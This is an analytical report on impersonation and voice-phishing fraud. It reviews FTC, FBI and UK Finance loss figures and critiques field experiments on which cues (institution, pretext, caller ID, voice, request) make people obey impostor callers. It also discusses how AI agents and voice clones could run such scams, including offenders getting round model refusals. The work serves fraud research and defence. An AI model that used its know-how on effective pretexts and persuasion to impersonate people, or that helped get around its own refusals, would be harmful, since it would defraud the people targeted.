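# How well AI agents impersonate people, and whether larger models do it better

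## Impersonation fraud and how its success is counted

Impersonation fraud is fraud in which the offender claims to be a particular person, or to act for a particular organisation, to win the target's trust. For example, a caller says that she works for the target's bank and that a thief is emptying the account, or an email in the chief executive's name tells the accounts department to pay an invoice immediately. Impersonation fraud by phone is called vishing, short for voice phishing. Language models can now write the messages and keep up the conversation, and speech systems can produce a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. How well AI systems do this compared with people, and whether larger models do it better, depends a good deal on what counts as success.

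It also depends on distinguishing impersonation from persuasion, deception and manipulation. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, honest or not, as when a doctor talks a patient into a vaccination. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief. A seller who winds back a car's mileage deceives the buyer without pretending to be anyone else. Manipulation is influence that bypasses people's reasoning by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. A salesman who keeps a lonely widower on the phone until he signs is manipulating him, even if everything he says about the product is true. Impersonation is narrower than these because the lie is about who is speaking, as when a man phones a pensioner and says he is a sergeant from the fraud squad.

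Results about persuasion don't automatically apply to impersonation, or vice versa. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts opinions on tax policy measures persuasion without a false identity. A successful impostor may need hardly any argument, because a target who believes the bank is calling may do what the caller asks.

### What the official figures count

People in the United States reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency. Business impersonators took nearly $1 billion of that and government impersonators about $920 million. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, counts over 1 million impostor reports among 3 million fraud reports of all kinds.

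*Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) reports that most of the reported impostor scams involved no financial loss, so the number of reports is not a count of successful frauds. Reports of government impostors rose by 40% in 2025, which an FTC consumer alert attributes partly to text messages demanding unpaid road tolls. A wave of cheap texts can greatly increase the number of reports even if no one loses much money.

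The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 32,424 complaints of government impersonation to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, up from 17,367 the year before. But the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so other impersonation cases appear under different categories. Fake technical support has its own category, with $2.1 billion in losses. So does business email compromise, where offenders break into or imitate business accounts to divert payments ($3.0 billion). Calls from someone pretending to be a grandson in trouble are classed as romance and confidence fraud. Adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would count some complaints twice, since the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI.

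In Britain, by contrast, losses to people posing as police or bank staff have fallen. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, shows them at their lowest since the series began in 2020, and well under half of the 2021 peak of £137.3 million. UK Finance counts only cases in which someone lost money, with one case per account.

| Source and category | Count in 2025 | Losses in 2025 | Losses against 2024 |
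|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, impostor scams | over 1 million reports | $3.5 billion | up nearly 20% |
| FBI, government impersonation | 32,424 complaints | $797.9 million | up 97% |
| UK Finance, police or bank staff | 6,016 cases | £55.5 million | down 18% |
| UK Finance, other organisations | 18,435 cases | £36.9 million | down 1% |
| UK Finance, chief executives | 197 cases | £5.6 million | down 53% |

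UK Finance thinks the fall in police and bank impersonation is likely due to public campaigns and warnings during the payment. Offenders may also have moved to investment, purchase and romance scams, which all reached record losses in the same year. Neither the American rise nor the British fall isolates the effect of AI. The FBI labels 22,364 complaints, with $893 million in losses, as "AI related", but the label means only that the complaint mentions AI. The count therefore misses victims who never suspected that the voice was synthetic and includes some who wrongly suspected it was.

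Underreporting makes these figures less reliable, and estimates that correct for it depend mostly on the multiplier chosen. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private complaints service). It estimates that all fraud may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, when reported losses were about $12.5 billion. For people aged 60 and over, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) gives the agency's range for 2025 as $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion, or about 4.5 to 40 times the $3 billion reported. *The Scam Economy*, a report by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1 to get $148.2 billion.

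Surveys can count fraud that victims never reported, because interviewers ask a sample of the public directly. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates 4.2 million fraud incidents in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, while the national reporting service recorded 299,046 offences. We can infer little about impersonation fraud from this fourteen-to-one gap, because the two counts cover slightly different crimes and 79% of the survey's incidents, mostly card fraud, involved no contact between victim and offender.

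The United States may never have one agreed total for scam losses. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended a government-wide estimate and a definition of scams, and the FBI disagreed with both. Even a perfect count of losses would not give a success rate, because that also requires the number of attempts.

### The chain from first contact to loss

An impersonation fraud has to get through four stages. The offender reaches the target, the target accepts the false identity, the target obeys the request, and nobody stops the money before it is gone. Researchers use the word compliance for the third stage, although in some studies it means only that people say they would obey. If a vertical bar stands for "given that", the success rate per attempt is

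P(loss) = P(reached) × P(accepts | reached) × P(obeys | accepts) × P(not stopped | obeys)

where each probability applies only to the people who got through every earlier stage. The rates below are invented. They show what happens to 10,000 attempts when one factor changes.

| Invented case | Reached | Accepts | Obeys | Not stopped | Losses per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 75 |
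| Acceptance doubles | 30% | 40% | 25% | 50% | 150 |
| Everyone reached accepts | 30% | 100% | 25% | 50% | 375 |
| Everyone accepts, but banks stop 90% | 30% | 100% | 25% | 10% | 75 |

Doubling one factor doubles the result, but no factor can exceed 100%. A flawless voice clone would multiply this offender's takings by five at most. A bank that stopped 90% of payments instead of 50% would cancel that gain.

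Even the second row probably overstates the offender's success. It assumes that the newly convinced are as likely to obey as the people a worse impostor would also have convinced. If the newly convinced are warier and only 10% of them obey, the total is 105 losses, not 150. This is a reason to be careful when inferring financial losses from any study that measures only belief.

The formula also leaves out the number of attempts. Expected losses are the success rate times that number, so a system that is no more convincing than a human caller, but much cheaper to run, can still do more harm. How much more an offender achieves with a model than with what they had before is usually called uplift, and it can come from a higher success rate or from more attempts.

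Most data cover only part of the chain. The FTC's reports mix people who dropped out at any stage after contact, while UK Finance counts only those who reached the end. Experiments with test calls mostly address the middle, by changing the cues a target uses to judge a caller (the displayed number, the voice, inside knowledge) or the pretext, the story the caller gives for the request. Ethics rules keep researchers from taking anyone's savings, so data on the last factor must come from elsewhere. One figure comes from the FBI, whose recovery team tried to recall payments in 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze 58% of the money. Those cases reached the team in time to try, so the share across all frauds is presumably lower. British victims of police and bank impersonation got 80% of their losses back, but where the bank paid the refund, the offender may still have kept the money.

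### Size, training and agents

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts text. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A smaller model can therefore take more compute than a larger one if it trains on enough text. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text takes twice the compute of a model with 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, though it is a fifth of the size. In studies, "scale" may mean either size or compute, and since leading developers seldom publish parameter counts, researchers often have to work with estimates.

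Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. It shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, what tone it takes and which requests it refuses. Developers can also use it to make a model more persuasive. If a large commercial model is more persuasive than a small one, the cause may be its size or its post-training, so the persuasion experiments across model sizes have to separate the two.

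An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It chooses an action, such as looking something up or speaking the next line of a call, receives the result, and chooses again, without a person directing each step. A system that finds the target's employer, places the call and answers the target's questions is acting as an agent, while a model that drafts one email for a human to send is not. An agent therefore does the offender's work in the chain as well as the writing.

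### What a model can do, tends to do and declines to do

Capability is what a model can do at its best, propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use without being pushed, and refusal is declining a request. None of the three can be worked out from the other two. For example, a model might play a convincing bank clerk once testers have removed its safeguards, but almost never claim a false identity unprompted and refuse nine out of ten requests to pose as a bank.

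Experiments can easily confuse a model's willingness to impersonate someone with its ability to do so. If a model places 100 test calls, refuses to continue in 60 and succeeds in 20, its success rate is 20% of all calls but 50% of the calls it didn't refuse. The lower figure describes what an offender would get from the product as sold, without trying to get around the refusals. The higher figure is closer to what a determined offender would get after bypassing them, though it may be too high because the refused calls may be the harder ones. A larger model with stricter post-training could score lower than a smaller one on the first figure even if it impersonates people better.

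### Reading the results

Many results in this field are differences between percentages, which can be stated in percentage points or as a relative change. Among people who reported a fraud to the FTC, the share who said they had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, an increase of 11 percentage points, or 41%. The gap between the two figures is wider for rare outcomes. A rise from 1% to 2% is one percentage point but a 100% increase, and headline writers usually choose the second figure.

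Odds ratios are harder to interpret. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, with 1 meaning no difference. If 10% of people obey a plain call and 20% obey a call with some added cue (invented rates again), the odds ratio is 2.25, close to the doubling in probability. If the rates are 50% and 80%, the odds ratio is 4, but the probability is only 1.6 times as high. An odds ratio of 4 therefore means roughly "four times as likely" only when the outcome is rare.

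Odds ratios usually come from regression, a method that compares groups while allowing for other differences between them. For example, the ONS uses it to find that women have higher odds than men of being victims of fraud, after adjusting for age, income and other factors. Each estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. If the interval for an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

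Results about size usually appear on a graph whose horizontal axis is logarithmic, meaning that each equal step multiplies the size by ten. A straight line on such a graph has the form

effect = a + b × log₁₀(size)

and every tenfold increase adds the same amount, b. With an invented b of 2 percentage points, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2 points, and the next 2 points cost another 90 billion parameters. One can read this as steeply diminishing returns. If developers keep multiplying size at a steady pace, though, the same line means a steady rise over time. Nor can any such line go on for ever when the effect is a percentage, because it would eventually pass 100%.

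A listener can catch many cloned voices just by suspecting every voice, so listening tests also need to count how often real voices are labelled fake. Suppose two people each hear 100 cloned voices and 100 real ones, and both label 80 of the clones as fake. The first also labels 20 of the real voices as fake, while the second labels 80. They catch the same number of clones, but the second listener can't tell the voices apart and just says "fake" most of the time. Psychologists measure the ability to tell them apart with d′ ("d-prime"), which is the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms, after both are converted to units of the normal distribution. It is about 1.7 for the first listener and zero for the second. A warning about voice clones can lead people to catch more of them without changing d′, in which case they also hang up on more genuine calls, such as those from their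 bank.

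## Test scam calls to university staff: which cues mattered

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on which cues make people believe and obey an impostor. In March 2017, researchers used an automatic dialler to ring 3,000 staff phones at Arizona State University. Each of ten versions of the call went to 300 numbers picked at random, so any difference in results beyond what chance can explain must come from differences between the calls.

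### How the calls worked

Tu and colleagues reviewed more than 150 real phone scams and chose seven attributes to vary. Two appeared on the phone's screen: the area code (Washington, toll-free or local) and a caller name, which most versions lacked. Three concerned the voice, which was either synthetic or a recording of a person, male or female, and American or Indian in accent. The last two were the institution the caller claimed to represent and the pretext for the call. Callers claimed to be from either the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, or the university's pay office, each with one frightening pretext and one attractive one.

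Tu and colleagues built a standard scam call and compared variations on it, because testing every combination would have taken 384 versions. The standard call came from a Washington number with no caller name, and a synthetic male American voice threatened a tax lawsuit from the IRS. Anyone who picked up heard a recorded announcement and could press 1 to continue. They then heard a request for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which American employers and authorities use to identify people. Then a researcher's real voice explained the study and asked whether the call had been convincing, and why.

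The system logged only that someone had typed a digit, not which digit, so Tu and colleagues couldn't tell real numbers from invented ones. They subtracted the 37 people who later said the call hadn't convinced them from the 148 who had typed something. They call the remaining 111, 3.7% of all numbers dialled, "possibly tricked". This may overcount, because it includes people who typed nonsense and hung up before the survey, or undercount, because someone who had just learned of falling for a scam might have claimed never to have believed it. Most calls went to voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message must be higher.

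The staff hadn't agreed to take part, since asking them would have revealed the test. The university's institutional review board, which vets research on people, therefore had to approve the deception. Tu and colleagues called each person only once and told the IT security group in advance, so that its help desk could reassure anyone who reported a call. The human resources department refused to let its name be used, so the researchers invented a pay office called "W-2 Administration", after the American tax form for wages. Instead of spoofing a real office's number, which means faking the number or name that a phone displays, they had the university's telephone service add a new entry to the staff directory.

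Some staff complained anyway, and the board paused the calls for about 12 hours, then let them continue. The journalism school had already emailed its staff a warning on the first day. The dialler mixed all ten versions of the call in random order, so the pause and the warning should have affected each version about equally.

| Claimed caller and pretext | Number shown | Voice | Pressed 1 | Typed digits | Possibly tricked, of 300 |
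|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS, tax lawsuit (standard call) | Washington | synthetic, male | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| IRS, tax lawsuit | toll-free | synthetic, male | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| IRS, tax lawsuit | local | synthetic, male | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| IRS, tax lawsuit | Washington | synthetic, female | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| IRS, tax lawsuit | Washington | human, male | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| IRS, tax lawsuit | Washington | human, male, Indian accent | 13 | 9 | 3 or 4 |
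| IRS, unclaimed tax return | Washington | synthetic, male | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Pay office, pay withheld | local | synthetic, male | 53 | 30 | 21 |
| Pay office, pay withheld | local, with office name | synthetic, male | 60 | 35 | 31 |
| Pay office, bonus | local | synthetic, male | 45 | 22 | 18 |

The paper gives 3 for the Indian accent, but only 4 fits its other counts and the total of 111.

### A familiar institution with a fitting pretext

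Calls claiming to come from the pay office succeeded far more often than calls claiming to come from the IRS. Tu and colleagues report that 39 of 600 pay-office calls succeeded (6.5%), compared with 3 of 600 IRS calls (0.5%). If the two kinds of call were equally effective, the probability of a gap at least this large (the p-value) would be less than 2 in 100 million.

The paper gives two accounts of which calls make up the 39. In the text, they are the calls from the withheld-pay and bonus versions without a displayed name, which add up correctly (21 + 18). The results table lists the two withheld-pay versions instead, which would total 52, so the text is presumably right.

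A bigger problem is that the institution, the pretext and the area code all changed together. In this comparison, the IRS calls showed a Washington number and the pay-office calls showed a local one. But another IRS version used a local number and tricked 6 people (2%), while the matching withheld-pay version tricked 21 (7%). The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 8.3, so the area code can explain only part of the difference.

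The effects of the institution and the pretext are harder to separate, because tax lawsuits come from tax authorities and pay problems come from employers. No version had the employer calling about something unrelated to work, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the familiar name and how much from the story. The IRS calls may also have done poorly because people already knew about this kind of scam. Most people who gave a reason for doubting those calls said they knew the IRS wouldn't ring like this or had heard of the scam. Calls from another outside institution might have done better if scams using its name were less well known.

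The pay office's advantage came early in the call. About 17.6% of the people in its three versions pressed 1 to continue, against 4.7% in the seven IRS versions. Of those who pressed 1, 55% typed digits for the pay office and 62% for the IRS. The familiar institution got more people to accept the caller, but there was no sign that it made those people more obedient. Comparing the 55% with the 62% isn't quite fair, because the few who stayed on the line for the IRS were probably the most trusting.

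### The displayed number and name

In their abstract, Tu and colleagues name spoofed caller ID as the key factor with a significant effect. Their test of the displayed name doesn't support this. Showing "W-2 Administration" on the screen raised the number possibly tricked from 21 to 31 out of 300, but the p-value was 0.147, above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

The p-value rises to 0.588 after a correction for running seven tests. The correction is needed because, even if none of the seven cues had any effect, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one test came out below 0.05. It multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on. The confidence interval for the displayed name runs from about -1.2 to +7.8 points, so the name may have helped a lot or not at all.

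The version with the displayed name had the highest rate of all, 10.3%, which may explain the emphasis on caller ID. But the same call without the name already reached 7%. ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey*, the university's own news report, calls the use of an internal institution the most significant finding, yet quotes Doupé recommending measures against spoofed caller ID. This experiment is weak evidence for such measures, though they may well be worthwhile.

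The area code is also part of caller ID, and its effect was nominally significant. Calls from a toll-free number tricked 12 of 300 people, and calls from a Washington number tricked 2 of 300 (p = 0.007, or 0.041 after correction). But Tu and colleagues chose this pair because it had the largest gap among the three area codes, and correcting for the other two pairs as well would raise the p-value to about 0.055. The result is also fragile because one more success in the Washington call would have raised the corrected p-value from 0.041 to about 0.11.

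People also drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of phone number. In the two pay-office versions without a displayed name, all the calls came from outside the university. Two people said the number had persuaded them that the university was calling, and three said it had shown them that the call was from someone else.

### Voice, accent and motive

The recorded human voice tricked 6 people out of 300 and the synthetic one 2. With a p-value of 0.155 the difference is not significant, but "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect". The confidence interval shows what the data leave open:

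difference = 6/300 − 2/300 = 1.33 points

standard error = √(0.0067 × 0.9933/300 + 0.02 × 0.98/300) = 0.935 points

95% interval = 1.33 ± 1.96 × 0.935 = about −0.5 to +3.2 points

The human voice may have been slightly less effective than the synthetic one, or it may have raised the success rate from 0.7% to almost 4%. Tu and colleagues made 300 calls per version, but they would have needed about 1,150 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 0.67% to 2%. They also used text-to-speech from 2017, so their results don't show whether current AI voices do as well as human callers. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* examines that question with 4,100 adults.

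The female synthetic voice tricked 10 people, and the male one tricked 2. The p-value is 0.020 before correction and 0.099 after it, and Tu and colleagues rightly treat the result as inconclusive. The comparisons for area code, gender and voice production all use the same baseline, the standard call with the male synthetic voice. If that call did badly by chance, the toll-free number, the female voice and the human voice would all look more effective than they are.

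The American-accented call tricked 6 people and the Indian-accented call 3 or 4, a difference too small to show which accent worked better. Two of the people who doubted the Indian-accented call gave the accent as a reason. Other studies suggest that accents can matter, but not always in the same direction. Ray, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Ethnicity on Susceptibility to Voice Phishing*, played AI-generated messages to 140 people and asked how likely they would be to give their card details. Native speakers of Spanish and Chinese were more willing when the voice had an American accent than when it had their own, while native speakers of Hindi were more willing with a Hindi accent. But these were answers to a paid survey, and someone who answered "somewhat likely" might hang up on a real caller. *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* measured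 behaviour instead, and reports that a standard, non-regional accent increased trust in an investment game, though the game involved no impostor.

Fear and reward worked about equally well. The frightening pretexts tricked 23 of 600 people and the attractive ones 19 of 600. Within the pay-office calls, the split was 21 to 18. The interval for the difference, about -1.4 to +2.7 points, rules out a very large advantage for either, at least with these four stories. More recent work adds little. Omer and Pöhn (2026), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, played fake voice messages to 12 people. The message meant to arouse fear and the one meant to arouse greed each got one person to say they would respond. The fear message used PayPal and the greed message used Amazon, so even a large sample couldn't have separated the effect of the motive from that of the company.

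### Live callers and what they asked for

*A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers* (Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, 2020) tested scam calls made by live callers, who, unlike a recording, can answer a suspicious question. One man and two women called students at the University of California, Irvine, always from a genuine campus number, and claimed to be from the registrar's office, the parking service or the IT office. Their 27 scripts combined three pretexts with different ways of frightening the student or building rapport, and different requests for information.

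The students had volunteered in return for a $15 gift card, and they knew that a scam call would come within three months. Even so, 58 of the 186 who picked up (31%) did what the caller asked. This rate isn't comparable with the 3.7% in Arizona, because Harris and colleagues excluded the 48 volunteers who never answered, while Tu and colleagues counted every number dialled. Many of the Irvine callers also asked for something fairly harmless.

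| Information requested | Pretexts that used it | Calls | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | registrar, IT office | 44 | 33 (75%) |
| Postal address | registrar | 33 | 17 (52%) |
| Computer's IP address | IT office | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| Licence plate number | parking | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| Social Security number | all three | 58 | 1 (2%) |
| Driver's licence number | parking | 17 | 0 |

Whether people gave out information depended heavily on what the caller asked for. Three-quarters of the students gave an email address, which anyone could usually look up in the campus directory, but only one of 58 gave a Social Security number. The pay-office calls in Arizona obtained Social Security digits more often, but they asked for only four digits and nobody had warned the staff. Two people there were suspicious because they expected a real pay office to ask for the whole number.

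The pretexts also had very different success rates: 37 of 85 calls for the registrar (44%), 18 of 51 for the IT office (35%) and 3 of 50 for parking (6%). Harris and colleagues explain this by targeting accuracy, which they define as

a = |P ∩ Q| / |Q|

where Q is the set of people the offender calls and P is the set of people the pretext suits. Every student registers for courses and has a computer account, so a is 1 for the registrar and the IT office. For parking it is 0.62, because only 62% of the students who got that call owned a car or had the use of one.

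Poor targeting can't account for most of the gap. About 31 of the 50 students in the parking group had a car, and even if all three successes came from them, the success rate among students with cars would be only about 10%. What the callers asked for probably explains much of the rest. Parking callers asked for licence details or a Social Security number, whereas the others could ask for an email address.

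Harris and colleagues still report higher odds of success for the registrar (odds ratio 3.00) and the IT office (4.09) than for parking in a regression that adjusts for the request. But the only request that parking shared with the other two was for the Social Security number, which succeeded in 0 of 17 parking calls and 1 of the 41 others. With only one success, the regression can't separate the effect of the pretext from that of the request, so these odds ratios deserve little weight. A pretext plausibly must suit its target, and the Arizona result is consistent with this, but the Irvine data don't measure how much it matters.

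A small experiment on belief supports the finding about sensitive requests. For *How Perceptions of Caller Honesty Vary During Vishing Attacks*, Armstrong, Jones and Siami Namin had 24 people read written versions of real scam calls in short pieces and rate the caller's honesty from 1 to 6 after each piece. The average rating began above 5. Three of the calls that asked for a password or PIN had a rating just before the request. Their average had already fallen to 2.45 at that point, and it dropped to about 1.9 at the request. When the caller wanted something that seemed harmless, such as a colleague's name, the average stayed around 5. The participants had time to think and knew that some of the speakers might be lying, so they were probably more suspicious than someone on the phone would be. Still, the pattern fits the Irvine results, and it helps explain why scammers collect harmless details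 first and use them to sound convincing in a later call.

Time since the warning made no detectable difference in Irvine. Of the students called one to two months after signing up, 30% gave in, compared with 32% of those called later. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, a 2016 Dutch experiment by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, suggests that a warning may wear off sooner than that. Four students phoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente, pretended that the target's computer was sending spam, and asked them to install a program. In the unwarned group, 12 of 26 complied. Among those called a week after receiving a leaflet about scams, 1 of 11 complied, compared with 6 of 11 among those called after two weeks. The groups were very small, and they were no longer fully random because people who couldn't remember the leaflet were moved to the unwarned group. Every target heard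 the same pretext, so the experiment can't show which cue led so many to comply. The caller's sex made no detectable difference, but with so few calls only a very large effect would have been detectable.

### Caller ID and authority: common in scams, little tested

These experiments give strong causal evidence only for institution and pretext taken together, and that evidence comes from staff at one university answering their desk phones. The sensitivity of the request also has a large effect. Much of the evidence for caller ID is that offenders fake it, along with what people say afterwards. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2024), a later cold-call study, found that nobody in the group without a warning complied, and an unknown number was a common reason. This suggests that an unfamiliar number puts people off, but it doesn't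 show that a familiar one would have persuaded them.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested something closer to the fraud that people fear, a call that appears to come from a relative's or friend's own number. The participants, seven pairs of relatives or friends, found it highly persuasive. But the call also used a clone of that person's voice, so it is unclear how much the number contributed. An experiment could measure the number's effect by keeping the voice and pretext the same and changing only whether the number was familiar, but it would need hundreds of people in each group.

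The evidence on authority is similar. *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks* (2020) analyses 86 real vishing attacks and lists authority among the most widely used principles, along with social proof (the suggestion that other people are doing the same) and distraction. This shows what offenders choose to do, but not whether it works, since they may be copying one another. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullee, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), visitors asked 118 employees in person for their office keys. Half of the visitors used authority to persuade them, and it had no significant effect. Among employees who hadn't been through an awareness campaign, 62.5% handed over their keys.

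## What older adults, victims and offenders show about trusting an impostor

The test calls in Arizona and California went to people who worked or studied at a university. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) tried a similar deception on 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was nearly 86, in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. About one in six went along with it. Most other evidence on why people trust impostors comes from those who reported a scam or lost money to one. Their accounts describe frauds that lasted far longer and cost far more than any in an experiment could, but the accounts are weaker evidence of why those frauds worked.

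### A fake agency contacts older people

The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing at Rush University Medical Center. The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force", which supposedly handled files essential to people's state pensions and health insurance. In October and November 2021 they posted two letters to each participant, emailed the 223 whose email addresses they had, and tried each person's phone twice. A live caller claimed there was suspicious activity on the person's file and asked for information to check whether the activity was legitimate. An ethics board allowed the study to go ahead without fresh consent, and the researchers were to explain the deception afterwards.

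| Response | People | Share of all 644 | Share of the 203 who responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never answered or rang back | 441 | 68.5% | – |
| Responded, but questioned the caller or refused | 97 | 15.1% | 48% |
| Went along with the caller | 106 | 16.4% | 52% |

The last group includes people who gave nothing away but never voiced any doubt, so its size overstates how many obeyed. About 12% of all participants gave personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Among the 203 who spoke to the caller, those shares were about 38% and 15%. Real offenders might succeed more often, because Yu and colleagues used an agency nobody had heard of and put little pressure on people.

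Yu and colleagues compared the three groups on 20 characteristics, and low awareness of scams most clearly distinguished those who went along with the caller. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean less awareness, those who went along averaged 2.55, compared with 2.25 for those who questioned the caller and 2.17 for those who never responded. The p-value was below 0.001, so the difference would remain significant after correcting for the 20 comparisons.

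People who questioned the caller also knew more about finance and were less likely to have dementia (4%, against 14% in each of the other groups). But when Yu and colleagues left out everyone with dementia, only the difference in scam awareness remained significant. The groups showed no detectable difference in age, education, loneliness, trust in others or whether they had reported a fraud in the past. The last result is a reason for caution about studies that identify vulnerable people by asking whether they have ever been victims.

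Every participant heard the same story, so the experiment can show who was vulnerable but not which cue persuaded them.

### People who lost money and people who didn't

For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. Of these, 47% had never engaged with the offender, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money. Fewer than 2% of the more than 90,000 people invited took part, so the percentages may not hold for scam targets in general.

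Only 15% of people targeted by fake tax collectors engaged with them and 3% lost money, compared with 64% and 32% for fake technical support. Fake tax collectors also did badly in Arizona.

Prior knowledge seems to help a lot. Among respondents who had heard of the scam before, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. The type of scam probably explains part of this gap, because a notorious tax scam is easier to recognise than a fake online shop. Still, the Chicago experiment, which didn't depend on anyone's memory of a fraud, also suggests that awareness helps.

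The evidence on isolation is less consistent. In the survey, people who had lost money were lonelier (4.5 against 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9), more often widowed or divorced, and more likely to have had nobody to discuss the offer with. Yu and colleagues found no link with loneliness. The results may differ because losing money to a fraud makes people lonelier. Isolation may also matter mainly at the point of payment, when a friend might have objected, and the Chicago experiment stopped well before that.

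### Stages and principles of persuasion

The best-known account of how an impostor builds trust over time comes from interviews with 20 victims of romance fraud, in which the offender poses as a partner online and then asks for money. Sixteen of them had lost money, between £300 and £240,000. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, divides the fraud into seven stages:

1. The victim hopes to find an ideal partner.
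2. The offender presents a profile that seems to fit.
3. The offender grooms the victim, often with daily messages for weeks or months.
4. The offender asks for money for the first time.
5. More requests follow, usually with a new crisis each time.
6. In a few cases, the offender pressures a victim who has run out of money into sexual acts on camera.
7. The victim falls for the same fraud again or for a new one.

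Not every victim goes through every stage. Many offenders started with a gift or a small sum and worked up, a technique psychologists call the foot in the door. Others began with a large request and settled for less. One man who couldn't afford £2,000 for an air fare sent half. Gradual commitment may help an offender, but it isn't necessary. One woman sent more than £90,000 over a weekend after about a month of messages, though nobody had asked her for anything before that.

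Grooming may matter more than the victim's knowledge of scams. One man broke off contact after two weeks when a supposed partner on a business trip to Nigeria asked for money. When interviewed, he was still in touch with a second impostor, who had claimed to live in Romania and had waited over a year before asking for anything. He believed that relationship was real. Grooming this slowly takes a human offender a lot of time, and researchers have since tested AI in week-long chats of this kind.

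Whitty's interviews also suggest that victims don't just ignore the evidence. Many asked for proof, and the offenders sent boarding passes and letters with copied logos. When something didn't fit, victims often explained it away. Near misses kept some of them in the scam, much as they keep gamblers playing. For example, the partner was about to fly in, then supposedly had an accident on the way to the airport.

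Romance-fraud researchers have used this model widely but have seldom tested it. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues) reviewed research published from 2000 to 2021 and found that it was the dominant framework. Most of the studies relied on victims, and only eight looked at offenders. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for "pig butchering", in which an online relationship leads to a fake cryptocurrency investment.

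Shorter frauds also start by making the contact seem plausible. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, which uses interviews with victims in China, describes a first stage that combines a familiar channel, a credible identity and a story that explains the contact. One victim got a message from a classmate's own account, and another was told that a bank card had been used for money laundering. This resembles the combination of institution and pretext that worked in Arizona.

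*Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) examines persuasion from the con artist's side. Stajano is a computer security researcher, and Wilson co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series whose presenters tricked members of the public on hidden camera and then gave the money back. Stajano and Wilson drew seven principles from these cons.

| Principle | What the con artist exploits |
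|---|---|
| Distraction | People miss the trick while something else holds their attention |
| Social compliance | People learn not to question authority |
| Herd | People relax when others seem to be taking the same risk |
| Dishonesty | Victims who did something illegal are reluctant to go to the police |
| Deception | People take things and strangers for what they appear to be |
| Need and greed | Strong desires make people easier to steer |
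| Time | People reason less when they have to decide quickly |

Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that this wasn't a controlled experiment. They observe that people recognise those they know well by face, voice or shared memories, but are bad at checking whether a stranger really is a police officer or a bank clerk. Impostors have therefore usually done better posing as strangers in such jobs than as people the victim knows. A good enough voice clone could change that, because it exploits the kind of recognition people have had most reason to trust.

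The cons also show how a live impostor can exploit a target's suspicion. When Wilson posed as a valet in Las Vegas, one driver refused to let him park his car because someone had robbed him that way before. Wilson suggested that the driver park it himself in front of the restaurant, where he could watch it, then asked for the keys, and the driver handed them over. In principle, a language model could improvise similarly.

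### Authority, urgency, secrecy and gradual commitment

These four tactics appear again and again in accounts of fraud, but the evidence that they work is uneven.

Interviews give plenty of support to the idea that people trust an impostor who appears to have authority. In one of the televised cons, a man stayed in a kitchen chair for over 20 minutes because a fake policeman had threatened to arrest him. In the survey, among people who engaged with the offender, those who lost money agreed more strongly that the offender had seemed official. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Stajano and Wilson cite, showed that people would give what they thought were severe electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. But Milgram measured obedience to a real experimenter, and authority had no significant effect in the field experiment with office keys.

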